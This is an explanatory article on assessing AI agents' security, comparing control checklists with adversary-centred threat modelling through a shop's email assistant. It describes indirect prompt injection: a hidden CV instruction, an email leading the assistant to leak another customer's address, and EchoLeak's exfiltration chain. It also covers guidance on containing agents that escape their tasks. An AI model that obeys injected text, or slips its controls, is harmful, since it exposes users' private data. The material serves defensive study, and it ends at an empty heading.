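# Adversary-centred threat modelling and control checklists in the security assessment of AI systems

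## What does each kind of assessment ask?

A security assessment of an AI system examines how well the system, and whatever it connects to, resists people who would misuse it. Assessors use two broad methods. One is the control checklist, a fixed list of requirements that assessors judge met or unmet, one by one, on stated evidence. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a permission, a log or a sandbox (a closed-off environment where a program can do little damage). The other method is adversary-centred threat modelling, which starts from an attacker. Assessors write down what the attacker wants and can do, then trace the routes that remain open despite the controls. Both methods come from ordinary computer security and are older than today's language models.

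### One assistant, two questions

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customer email. The model reads each message, looks up what it needs in the order database, and sends a reply.

An assessor with a checklist asks whether the shop restricts the assistant's access to the database, logs its queries, and reviews the logs. The shop produces a permissions file showing that the assistant has read-only access to orders, a month of logs, and the initials of whoever reviewed them. This evidence meets all three requirements.

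An assessor who starts from an attacker would instead ask what a dishonest customer could obtain by writing to the assistant. Any customer may write in, so the assistant's account can read every customer's orders. If an email can get the assistant to look up a stranger's order and copy the delivery address into its reply, the dishonest customer obtains the stranger's home address. The permissions allow that query, and the log records it accurately, but a reviewer may not notice the entry a week later among several thousand similar lines.

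Neither assessor has made a mistake. One established that the measures exist and run, and the other found a harm that they don't prevent. A checklist can just as easily catch something that a threat model misses. An analyst focused on what customers can do by email might never ask whether a former employee's password still works, but a checklist with an item about old accounts would have caught the problem.

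### The working vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, but the definitions aren't uniform. NIST's *Glossary* gathers them from many documents and warns readers not to take them as "official" or "preferred".

An asset, in the broadest definition under NIST's *asset* entry, is anything that has value to a person or organisation. That takes in the shop's servers and customer records, and also its reputation. (A narrower definition on the same page, "anything that can be transferred", would seem to leave reputation out.)

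A threat actor is a person, group or other entity able and inclined to harm a system. Definitions under NIST's *threat actor* entry differ; one mentions only posing a threat, and another mentions the capability to do harm. The taxonomy in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) includes insiders, competitors, suppliers, partners and customers, as well as the foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs that people tend to picture, so the dishonest customer is a standard choice of threat actor. It characterises adversaries by capability, intent and targeting (how far they are after this organisation in particular). It also covers employees' mistakes, worn-out equipment and floods. An analysis that starts from an attacker necessarily leaves those out, so somebody has to assess them another way.

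A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. NIST traces most vulnerabilities to controls that are missing or weak. A checklist is good at finding missing controls, but weak ones are much harder to find with it unless the requirement specifies how strong the control must be. NIST also notes that vulnerabilities can emerge over time, as changes in the business, the technology and the threats leave once-adequate controls inadequate. For example, the shop's permission scheme might have been sound until the shop let a language model use it.

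NIST counts technical, management and operational measures as controls, including review procedures that people carry out, as long as they protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system and its information. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people can't read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter it undetected, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it.

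NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect, or take data out. For the shop, that means the staff login, the database server's network connection, the inbox, and the outgoing replies, since data can leave through them. The inbox is an odd item on this list because the shop wants strangers to use it and so can't close it.

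Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. For attacks, NIST splits the likelihood in two: the chance that someone tries, and the chance that an attempt does harm. An organisation may combine them by taking the higher value, the lower one, or a weighted average, or by some other rule, as long as it makes the rule explicit. Suppose the shop rates the chance that a customer tries at 8 out of 10 and the chance that trying does harm at 2. The overall likelihood is then 8, 2, or 5 (with equal weights), depending only on the rule. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement.

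### Why an email can give orders

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for taking discretionary actions. In such a system, a language model plans and acts through tools, often over many steps. The scaffolding is ordinary code that passes text to the model and reads its output. When the output calls for a database query, the code runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input.

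NIST limited its request to agents whose actions leave persistent changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. An email sent to a customer is arguably such a change. If the shop's assistant only drafted replies for a clerk to send, it would be less clear whether the request covered it.

The most important attack for the shop is prompt injection, in which someone who isn't entitled to instruct a model places instructions in its input. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, such as an email, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

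Prompt injection is possible because a developer joins instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treats the response as if a firm boundary had separated them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no such boundary exists. A language model receives one run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, so the shop's instructions and the customer's email are both just earlier tokens. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV directing the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as part of its task.

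In his title, David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the usual language for querying a database, and in SQL injection an attacker types something into a web form that the database then runs as a command. The problem looks the same, since data is treated as instructions in both attacks, but SQL injection has a reliable fix. Developers can use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command, whatever it contains. For language models, researchers have tried detecting injection attempts, training models to give the developer's instructions priority, and marking which parts of the input are data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They can make a successful attack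 less likely, but they don't rule it out as parameterised queries do.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This conclusion is about the language models of late 2025, and a different kind of model could change its premise. It also covers only the model, which is one part of the agent. The code around the model can still block a query, however much an email has influenced the model's output, and he would put most of the defensive effort there.

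He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges manipulates into making a request on their behalf. The shop's assistant fits this description because it is allowed to read every order and it talks to customers, who are not. This view suggests assessing the worst case by imagining that the customer had the assistant's tools directly. For the design, he borrows a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule the assistant, while reading one customer's email, could query only that customer's orders. An injected instruction could still produce a silly reply, but it could not reveal another customer's address, assuming that the shop can tell who really sent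 the email.

### Three places to start

Threat modelling can start from the attacker, the assets, or the design of the system, and the adversary-centred form starts from the attacker. NIST has three "analysis approaches" that roughly match these starting points.

A threat-oriented analysis starts with who might attack and what they might do, and develops scenarios from there. The analyst identifies vulnerabilities as they become relevant to the scenarios, and infers the impacts from what the adversary intends. In the shop example, an analyst who starts with the dishonest customer soon notices that this person might want a refund they aren't owed at least as much as a stranger's address.

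An asset- or impact-oriented analysis starts with the consequences the organisation fears and the assets it must not lose, then works back to the events that could cause the harm and the people who might seek it. Here the analyst starts with "customer addresses leak" and lists the possible causes. These include the email route, but also a stolen backup, which doesn't involve the assistant.

A vulnerability-oriented analysis starts with exploitable weaknesses or with what NIST calls predisposing conditions, which are existing conditions that make harm more or less likely, such as a computer having no outside network connection. The analyst then looks for events that could exploit them and for the consequences. At the shop, the analysis would start from the fact that the assistant's account reads every order. This approach is the closest match to starting from the system design, but the match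 is loose because a designer with a new diagram may not know of any weaknesses yet.

All three approaches consider the same factors in a different order, but NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results and leave some risks unidentified. Its remedy is to analyse the system again from a second starting point. In the shop example, thinking about the customer's motives revealed the undeserved refund, and thinking about the addresses revealed the stolen backup.

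NIST also considers it more useful to analyse how vulnerabilities could be exploited together than to analyse them separately, since some are exposed only after an attacker has exploited others. In the shop's case, giving the assistant broad access to private data or letting strangers steer its queries would do little harm alone, but together they could leak an address. A checklist that assesses items one at a time has no natural place for this combination.

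A control checklist is most similar to NIST's vulnerability-oriented approach, since an unmet requirement is a kind of weakness. An analyst using that approach also asks what could exploit the weakness and what the consequences would be, while an assessor using a pure checklist only records that the requirement is unmet.

### STRIDE, and why most assessments are mixtures

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six categories of threat, each of which violates a property a secure system should have.

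| Category | Property at stake | A question about the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Can someone write in as another customer? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can anyone alter the order data that the assistant reads? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can credibly deny what they did) | Could a customer deny having sent a request, with no record to settle it? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Can a reply carry someone else's data? |
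| Denial of service | Availability | Can a flood of email stop the assistant from answering? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can the writer of an email make use of the assistant's database rights? |

Analysts usually apply the categories to a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes and data stores, the outside parties, and the data moving between them. They add trust boundaries, lines that mark where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. They then ask which of the six could happen at each element of the diagram.

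This puts STRIDE somewhere between the two methods. Like a checklist, it has fixed categories, so two analysts will at least ask the same questions, and everyone can tell when they have finished. But the categories describe what an attacker does rather than what the owner has done to protect the system, so the analyst has to think about misuse from the start. Used alone, STRIDE doesn't include an attacker with a goal. It produces threats for each element separately, and someone still has to combine them into an attack route.

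The result also depends on what the analyst already knows. Prompt injection is not one of the six STRIDE categories. An analyst who understands language models will see that the arrow from the customer to the assistant crosses a trust boundary and list the attack under elevation of privilege. One who doesn't may consider whether somebody could alter the email in transit, decide that this is unlikely, and move on to the rest of the diagram.

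Most real assessments mix control checklists with adversary-centred threat modelling. NIST's guide formally defines a control assessment as determining how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome, which goes beyond checking whether they are present. It is hard to judge whether the shop's permissions produce the desired outcome without some idea of who would try to get round them. Similarly, an analyst who traces a dishonest customer's routes needs an inventory of the controls along the way, and a completed checklist is a convenient source.

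How to combine the two kinds of assessment for AI agents was an open question at the start of 2026. In its January request, NIST noted that not every threat applies to every agent and asked the public how to assess the security of a particular system.

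## How does a control checklist assess an AI system?

A checklist assessment determines whether a particular system meets a requirement in a published standard. US federal agencies follow a procedure that NIST set out in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A, 2022). The procedure works in much the same way for an AI agent as for a payroll system, because it covers how to gather evidence about a control, whatever the control protects.

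### One requirement, from text to verdict

Suppose the shop wants its email assistant certified under AIUC-1, a security, safety and reliability standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Christian Schneider, who reviews the architecture of agent systems, writes in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) that requirement B006 of the standard is to "Prevent unauthorized AI agent actions".

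The shop and its auditor first set the scope by deciding whether "the assistant" means only the model and the code around it, or also the order database and the mail server. They also decide which requirements apply. AIUC-1 has core requirements, which apply by default, and supplemental ones, which an organisation opts into depending on what its agent can do and where it runs. A signed Statement of Applicability records the outcome, and anything missing from it goes untested. Suppose the shop's statement includes B006.

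The next step is to set the assurance level, which is how confident the assessor must be in the verdict. SP 800-53A lets the assessor vary the depth and coverage of the assessment, and each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. For B006, a basic assessment might mean reading one configuration file, while a comprehensive one might mean trying every service the assistant could conceivably reach.

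The auditor then requests evidence. AIUC-1 breaks each requirement into numbered evidence items, and B006.1 is the configuration showing which backend services, APIs and MCP servers the agent may reach. An API lets one program call another, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect models to tools. The shop sends a file that names two services, the order database and outgoing mail.

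SP 800-53A gives the assessor three methods for weighing this evidence:

- To examine is to read or inspect something. The assessor reads the file and compares it with the system's design.
- To interview is to question the people involved. The assessor asks the developer who may change the file, and whether anyone has.
- To test is to exercise the control under set conditions and compare what happens with what should happen. The assessor has the assistant's code call a service that isn't in the file, such as the one that issues refunds, and checks that the call fails.

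The methods can produce conflicting results, which is a good reason to use more than one. The file might be correct while the code ignores it, and only the test would reveal that. Or the developer might mention in the interview that he adds the refund service every December to cope with returns. An assessor who only examined the file and ran the test in June would miss this.

SP 800-53A splits a control into smaller statements and allows two findings for each, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The shop could therefore meet the requirement to have a list of permitted services but fail the requirement to control changes to that list. If nobody approves the developer's December addition, the finding on controlling changes is "other than satisfied".

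The shop can now fix the problem or seek an exception, which is a written decision to live with an unmet requirement. A careful exception includes a reason, an expiry date and a compensating control, a substitute measure that covers some of the same risk, which here might be a daily cap on refunds. In federal practice, the assessor doesn't grant exceptions. A senior official responsible for the system decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so the person who reports the problem is at least not the one with a reason to dismiss it.

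Sign-off closes the process. Under AIUC-1 an accredited auditor issues a certificate that lasts a year, with retests every quarter.

The verdict depends largely on how the auditor interprets the word "unauthorized". If the auditor relies on B006.1 alone, the shop passes, because the assistant can reach only the order database and outgoing mail. But the assistant needs only those two services to send a dishonest customer someone else's address. The text also supports a stricter reading, under which an auditor could fail the shop because looking up an order for someone who didn't place it is itself an unauthorised action.

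### The lists an assessor can choose from

The most established list is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which dates from 2008. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Version 5.0.0 came out in May 2025 with 17 chapters, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, and roughly 350 requirements, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. The chapters cover topics such as authentication, file handling and cryptography.

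ASVS has three cumulative levels, so an application at level 2 must also meet everything in level 1. Yardeni (2026) explains in the course *What's new in ASVS v5* that the levels are now relative and risk-based, and that level 1 no longer stands for a "minimum". The project also redistributed the requirements among the levels to make it easier to get started.

ASVS applies to web applications, web APIs and web services. In the shop's case, it covers the staff login page and the interface to the order database, which are worth assessing with or without a language model. A customer's email that steers the model is a different kind of problem. OWASP has a separate project for AI systems, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which uses the ASVS format of numbered requirements and three levels. Its 2025 drafts covered topics from the handling of training data to the permissions of autonomous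 agents.

NIST plans to produce similar checklists by adapting SP 800-53, its large general catalogue of controls, through overlays. Each overlay tailors a selection of those controls to a particular kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five AI use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. The shop's assistant would probably fall under single agents. An assessor can't use the concept paper as a checklist, because it describes which overlays NIST intends to write but not their requirements.

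The overlays are separate from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, which is also in progress. In a preliminary draft of the profile, NIST asked reviewers whether its topics would help them prioritise "cybersecurity outcomes for AI". An outcome is a result to aim for, and an organisation still has to choose controls that achieve it.

AIUC-1 is the closest of these lists to a finished checklist for agents. Schneider counts about fifty requirements under six principles: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders helped develop it, and its publisher revises it every quarter. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes this fast, but two certificates issued nine months apart may cover different requirements. Schneider found that a mapping from May 2026 still cited requirement E007, on approving system changes, although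 the current index marks it as retired. ASVS changes more slowly but has the same problem. Its remedy is to include the version when citing a chapter, section and requirement, as in "v5.0.0-6.2.1".

### Risk lists that people use as checklists

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a list of ten risks, from ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) to ASI10 (Rogue Agents), though it looks like a short checklist. Schneider distinguishes this list of ways an agent fails from AIUC-1, which sets out what an organisation must be able to show.

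Suppose the shop's assessor reaches ASI01, the risk that an attacker redirects the agent to the attacker's own goal. A tick could mean that the shop has discussed the risk, that it has some measure against it, or that no email can redirect the assistant. If David C is right about language models, nobody can honestly claim the last. Two assessors who tick the box for different reasons will produce identical forms for quite different systems.

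The OWASP Top 10 gives mitigations for its ten risks, but they are advice and don't specify what evidence would show that the shop has followed them well enough. To fill this gap, OWASP published a mapping from the ten risks to AIUC-1 requirements, where an auditor can find evidence items.

Risk lists are still useful for helping people think of risks they might miss. ASI06, on poisoning an agent's memory, would prompt the shop to ask whether its assistant carries anything over from one email to the next. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning can serve the same purpose. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) include the taxonomy in the agency's security work on AI, next to a framework for managing AI risks. Neither the taxonomy nor the framework is a control checklist.

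### What NIST published about rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released voluntary guidance on agents that break out of their assigned tasks. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes during tests of AI models.

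NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence (SI) agents", but the subject is broader than the term suggests, because their description closely follows the one NIST gave for AI agents in January.

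It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Many of the items under the first practice are clearly controls. One is to "Limit SI agent network access, via a strict allowlist where possible" (an allowlist is a list of the only destinations the agent may contact). Others are to restrict an agent's access to what its task needs and to have a way to shut it down quickly. The later stages contain more procedure. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include planting "canaries" to catch agents that have left their boundaries, preserving logs after an incident, and replaying the incident before a restart to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

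The document contains a list of controls, since NIST counts procedures as controls, but it falls short of a control checklist. An assessor marking the allowlist item would have to decide what "strict" means, who judges what was "possible", and what evidence to request. The agencies link many items to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general set of security outcomes, which helps an organisation find related guidance but doesn't define a pass. The National Law Review piece notes that the document is expressly not compliance guidance, then predicts that its practices will become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable, in which case somebody will have to add the missing tests.

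The document also applies only partly to the shop. It covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. In a footnote, the agencies exclude prompt injection as a primary cause, reasoning that an agent following an injected instruction has been instructed, even if by an attacker. An assistant that leaked an address because of an instruction in an email would therefore not have caused a control incident. Restricting the assistant's access would help against both prompt injection and control incidents.

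Security entrepreneur Ariel Parnes (2026) made a different complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, arguing that the playbook leaves victims exposed. The agencies ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But they wrote the playbook for the people running the agents, not for companies that somebody else's agent has broken into.

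NIST followed this in November with *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop it had held in May. The workshop had a wider subject, and the report mentions misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. The report collects participants' views and names areas for future work, such as updating NIST's guidelines on incident response, so it isn't a checklist either.

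### What a fixed list does well

Two assessors with the same list will at least look at the same things. OWASP says the primary aim of ASVS is to even out the range of coverage and rigour that buyers find in the market, where "we tested your application" can mean anything from an hour with an automated scanner to a month of skilled work. Yardeni suggests using ASVS as a baseline for procurement. A buyer who asks two suppliers for level 2 can compare their answers item by item.

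A checklist also makes the work easier to delegate. An expert has to write each requirement, but a less experienced colleague can often check it, and sometimes a program can. Yardeni includes automated software tests among the uses of ASVS. The shop could turn "the assistant cannot reach the refund service" into a test that runs every time a developer changes the code, which is more often than any team of analysts would check it by hand.

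Testing a control works best when ordinary code enforces it. For example, a call to a forbidden service either fails or succeeds. If the control is an instruction to the model not to discuss refunds, one successful test is weak evidence, because the model may respond differently to the next email, or even to the same email sent again.

Fixed lists are perhaps most valuable to organisations that would otherwise do very little. CISA publishes baseline security goals for ordinary computer systems. NIST already had a much fuller framework, but CISA (2023) explained that many organisations wanted help deciding which practices mattered most and making the case for them internally. The same reasoning applies to a shop with one IT person, who won't read several hundred pages about AI but might well turn on logging if it is on a short list. In a later edition, CISA describes the goals as a core set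 with known value in reducing risk, but "not comprehensive".

### Judging items one at a time

The main weakness of a control checklist is that it assesses each item separately, so it can miss risks that arise from a combination, such as the shop's broad database access and open inbox. A system can pass every item and still have such a risk.

Schneider describes a company assistant that reads email, retrieves documents, makes a plan and calls tools. He imagines reviewing it with STRIDE one component at a time, but a checklist would have the same problem. Every component passes because access to the mailbox is authenticated and limited, the retrieval step filters its inputs, only authorised people have access to the model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the tools have an allowlist and permission checks.

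He then compares this result with EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. In this type of attack, text from outside influences what the assistant retrieves, the retrieved material changes the goal of its plan, the plan leads to a tool call, and the tool call sends data out. Nobody forges an identity or breaks a login, and each component works as designed, so the fault lies in the sequence of steps, which the form has no item for.

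Stricter items wouldn't necessarily help. The shop could block this attack by forbidding the assistant to read email from strangers, look up orders, or send replies. Any one of these bans would be enough, but the shop bought the assistant to do all three. A checklist for many organisations can't reasonably prohibit functions that most of them need, so it permits each one with conditions.

Defenders of checklists can reasonably reply that a list can include a requirement about a combination. Schneider himself checks every type of session that an agent runs for what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which the agent can see private data, reads text that an outsider may have written, and is able to send information out. The checklist item might be "no session combines all three", which an assessor could judge from a diagram. The shop's assistant would fail. To pass, the shop would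 have to remove one of the three, for example by giving the assistant only the sender's privileges, as David C suggests.

A control checklist can work well for combinations of items that somebody has already recognised, but it can't cover all the others because there are too many to write down. A list of fifty items has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, and finding the few that matter requires some idea of what an attacker would want from them.

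Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how much existing guidance leaves out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to a NIST request for information. They scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents, using a three-point scale, and expected an average of at least 2. Threats arising from agents' unpredictability averaged 1.231 across the frameworks, and data leakage averaged 1.340.

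These scores deserve some caution. The researchers had a generative model propose about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the initial expert review. They deliberately sought threats that earlier NIST publications didn't cover, which makes low scores for existing frameworks less surprising. They also report that no framework covers a majority of any category, but that the best one has 65.3% coverage overall. These results are hard to reconcile unless they measure coverage differently. The study still illustrates that a list can only include what its writers had thought of by the time they published it.

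A control checklist can include the whole of adversary-centred threat modelling as a single item, which requires the organisation to look for threats itself. OWASP's standard for desktop software, *TCASVS*, has more than 130 requirements, and its first chapter is "Architecture and Threat Modeling". NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to red-team their controls before deployment by having an authorised group attack them.

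The assessor still has to decide when to tick the box for a threat model. The assessor can easily confirm that the shop has one, that it is dated this year, and that the right manager signed it, but a document that considered only stolen laptops would pass all three checks. The checklist would be better if it also required, for example, an entry for every channel through which outsiders can send text to the assistant. But to judge whether the shop has traced those channels properly, the assessor has to work out where an attacker could go from each of them.

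## How does an adversary-centred analysis work, step by step?

An adversary-centred analysis has six steps. The analyst chooses which attackers to consider, states what each one wants, records the defences already in place, traces the routes to each goal, looks for attack steps that many routes share, and decides what to change. Published methods divide the work differently, but most include these six steps in some form.

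### Choosing the attackers

Analysts usually choose threat actors by intent, capability and access. Intent is what the actor wants and how badly. Capability covers skill, money and time. Access is what the actor can reach before the attack begins. A foreign intelligence service has far more capability than the shop could resist, but it probably has no interest in the shop's customers. The dishonest customer has little skill, but he wants something the shop has and can write to the assistant whenever he likes. A former employee whose password still works has better access than either.

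Analysts can choose attackers from existing lists instead of inventing their own. *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) collects several of these lists. One, from Intel, has 22 types of attacker, including competitors, thieves and untrained employees. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) describes how Intel later added each type's typical motivation.

Between 1999 and 2003, Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues at Microsoft wrote the most detailed profiles in Shostack's collection. They sorted FBI data on cyber-attacks by motivation (curiosity, fame, personal gain or national interest) and by skill, from people who can only run other people's tools to highly trained specialists. This produced eight groups, which they described as fictional characters. One is a computer technician who repeatedly attacks her local library's website to contest a 25-cent fine. Someone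 like her is probably more likely to attack the shop than a spy is.

Aucsmith's two axes don't include access, which matters a great deal for the shop. Its assistant reads email from anyone, so even an attacker with very little skill can add text to the model's input.

### From a goal to a change

It helps to state each goal as an observable event. "The customer learns another customer's address" is better than "the customer compromises the assistant", because two analysts could disagree about whether the assistant was compromised.

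The analyst then lists the existing defences, which at the shop are the read-only permissions, the query log and the review of that log. A good analysis assumes that the attacker knows about them too. With the goal and the defences written down, the analyst can trace routes forwards from each place where an outsider can get in, and backwards from the goal. For the stranger's address, that produces at least four:

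- A customer sends an email with an injected instruction. The assistant looks up the stranger's order and puts the address in its reply.
- A customer poses as the stranger and asks where the parcel is going. The assistant looks up the order and answers.
- A former employee logs in with an old password and reads the order.
- A thief steals a backup of the database.

For each step, the analyst notes what the attacker needs and which defence could stop it. Here the read-only permissions stop none of the four steps, and the log can only help the shop discover the attack afterwards.

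Both email routes depend on the assistant's query returning a delivery address. If the shop changes the code so that the query returns only the contents and status of an order, both routes fail, however persuasive the email is, because the model never receives the address. But the assistant can then no longer tell honest customers where their parcels are going. David C's rule, which would limit the assistant to the sender's own orders, restricts honest customers less but doesn't stop an impostor unless the shop can verify who sent the email.

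Neither change affects the old password or the stolen backup. The shop could close the account and encrypt its backups, or decide that one of these routes is unlikely enough to leave open and write down why. Potter (2016), in *Practical Threat Modeling*, points out that developers can use the results when deciding how to code defensively, network operators when choosing controls, and managers when adjusting spending.

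### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

A kill chain makes it easier to trace an attacker's route by modelling an attack as a series of stages, any of which a defender may interrupt. The best-known example in computer security comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term from US military doctrine, where it describes the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage.

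They were worried about well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military and commercial secrets. Ordinary incident response, they argued, made two bad assumptions about such groups: that the response should begin after the break-in, and that the break-in resulted from a flaw somebody could fix. They proposed studying the whole intrusion instead, in seven stages, and listing the defences available at each. This is a simplified version of their table:

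| Stage | What the intruder does | Detect | Deny | Disrupt, degrade or deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Website analytics | Firewall rules | None listed |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a deliverable file | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | None listed |
| Delivery | Sends the file, often by email | Vigilant users | Proxy filter | Antivirus scanning in transit, queuing |
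| Exploitation | Gets the code to run | Intrusion detection on the computer | Patching | Data execution prevention |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | Intrusion detection on the computer | Confining programs to one part of the file system | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Directs the computer from outside | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Intrusion prevention, slowing or redirecting the connection |
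| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves to other computers | Audit log | None listed | Limits on network capacity, decoy systems |

The original also has an empty column for destroying the attacker's capability. Defenders can fill in the same grid with what they own and look for gaps. In the published version, the last stage has no entry under "deny", so a company that relied on these examples could notice a theft in progress or slow it down, but not prevent it.

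The intruder has to complete every stage, so blocking any one of them defeats that attempt. Hutchins and colleagues were more interested in the next attempt. Intruders reuse tools and servers because replacing everything each time is expensive, and defenders can recognise whatever is reused. The researchers therefore advise defenders to keep investigating after a successful block. If a filter stops a malicious email, analysts should still work out what the attachment would have done, since the next copy may arrive by another path.

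Their case study covers three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference, with a malicious attachment. The next day another email arrived from the same sender, with a different subject but the same hidden installer. On 23 March the company received an email with a new sender, new recipients and an unrelated subject. Its attachment exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about, and that Microsoft would not patch until May. But the intruders had sent the email through an internet address they had used on 4 March, and the installer and backdoor were also unchanged. The defenders recognised the overlap and blocked the attempt.

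The case is good evidence that defenders can detect an attacker using a new exploit if the attacker repeats other parts of earlier intrusions. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Lockheed Martin's own staff chose the example and don't report how many intrusions shared nothing with earlier ones. They would also have been least likely to notice those intrusions. Their broader claim that such aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders" depends on defenders adapting faster than intruders do.

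### Is an attack really a chain?

Critics object that the kill chain is linear and centred on the network perimeter. Intruders may return to reconnaissance once inside, or skip stages. The shop's former employee needs no malicious file, exploit or backdoor, because the old password is enough. The dishonest customer also installs nothing, which is one reason researchers have proposed separate kill chains for AI agents.

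The model itself partly supports the complaint about the perimeter. Six of its seven stages describe getting in and keeping a connection open, and the seventh covers everything the intruder does afterwards, from moving between computers to deleting the data. A company that spread its budget evenly over the stages would spend little on the one where the damage occurs.

Defenders of the model can reply that Hutchins and colleagues designed it specifically for espionage that relies on malicious software and acknowledged that intrusions might be a broader class of problem. The model also allows for defences inside the network. MITRE (2012), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, recommended analysing the whole chain, with incident detection and response after the exploit stage and extra protection for the most important assets.

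This is a fair answer to the complaint about the perimeter, since a defender can add internal controls without changing the model. It only partly answers the complaint about linearity. An analyst can skip the stages that don't apply, but the "actions on objectives" stage is so broad that it gives little guidance on what an intruder with a valid password might do next.

### Tactics and techniques

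MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has much more detail on that part of an attack. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace the catalogue to exercises on a live section of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. The exercises assumed that the attacker had already got in, and both teams needed common names for what the attacker did next.

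A tactic in ATT&CK is an attacker's immediate aim, such as obtaining login credentials. A technique is a way to achieve it, such as extracting stored passwords from the operating system. ATT&CK also records procedures, the specific ways real groups have carried out a technique. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques under 15 tactics for business networks.

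ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with the ordered phases of the kill chain and calls the two models complementary. An analyst could use the kill chain's seven stages to outline an attack on one page, then use ATT&CK to list what the intruder might do at each stage and what traces it would leave. Strom and colleagues consider models such as the kill chain and STRIDE useful for understanding an attacker's general goals, but too coarse to show how one action leads to another or which defence applies to each.

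The entries in ATT&CK come mainly from public reports of real incidents, with some from research on attacks that adversaries are likely to adopt. This keeps the catalogue realistic but makes it incomplete. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, although MITRE also takes private reports into account. A technique's absence from ATT&CK is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses it.

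Strom and colleagues warn that covering every technique in a catalogue of hundreds is unrealistic, although companies do treat the catalogue as a checklist and count the techniques they "cover". The researchers' example is a standard command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are, and administrators run it all day to fix connections. Alerts for every use would overwhelm analysts, so keeping a record may be enough. Even a complete record would not cover the technique, because an intruder can get the same information in other ways.

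### Attack-tree arithmetic

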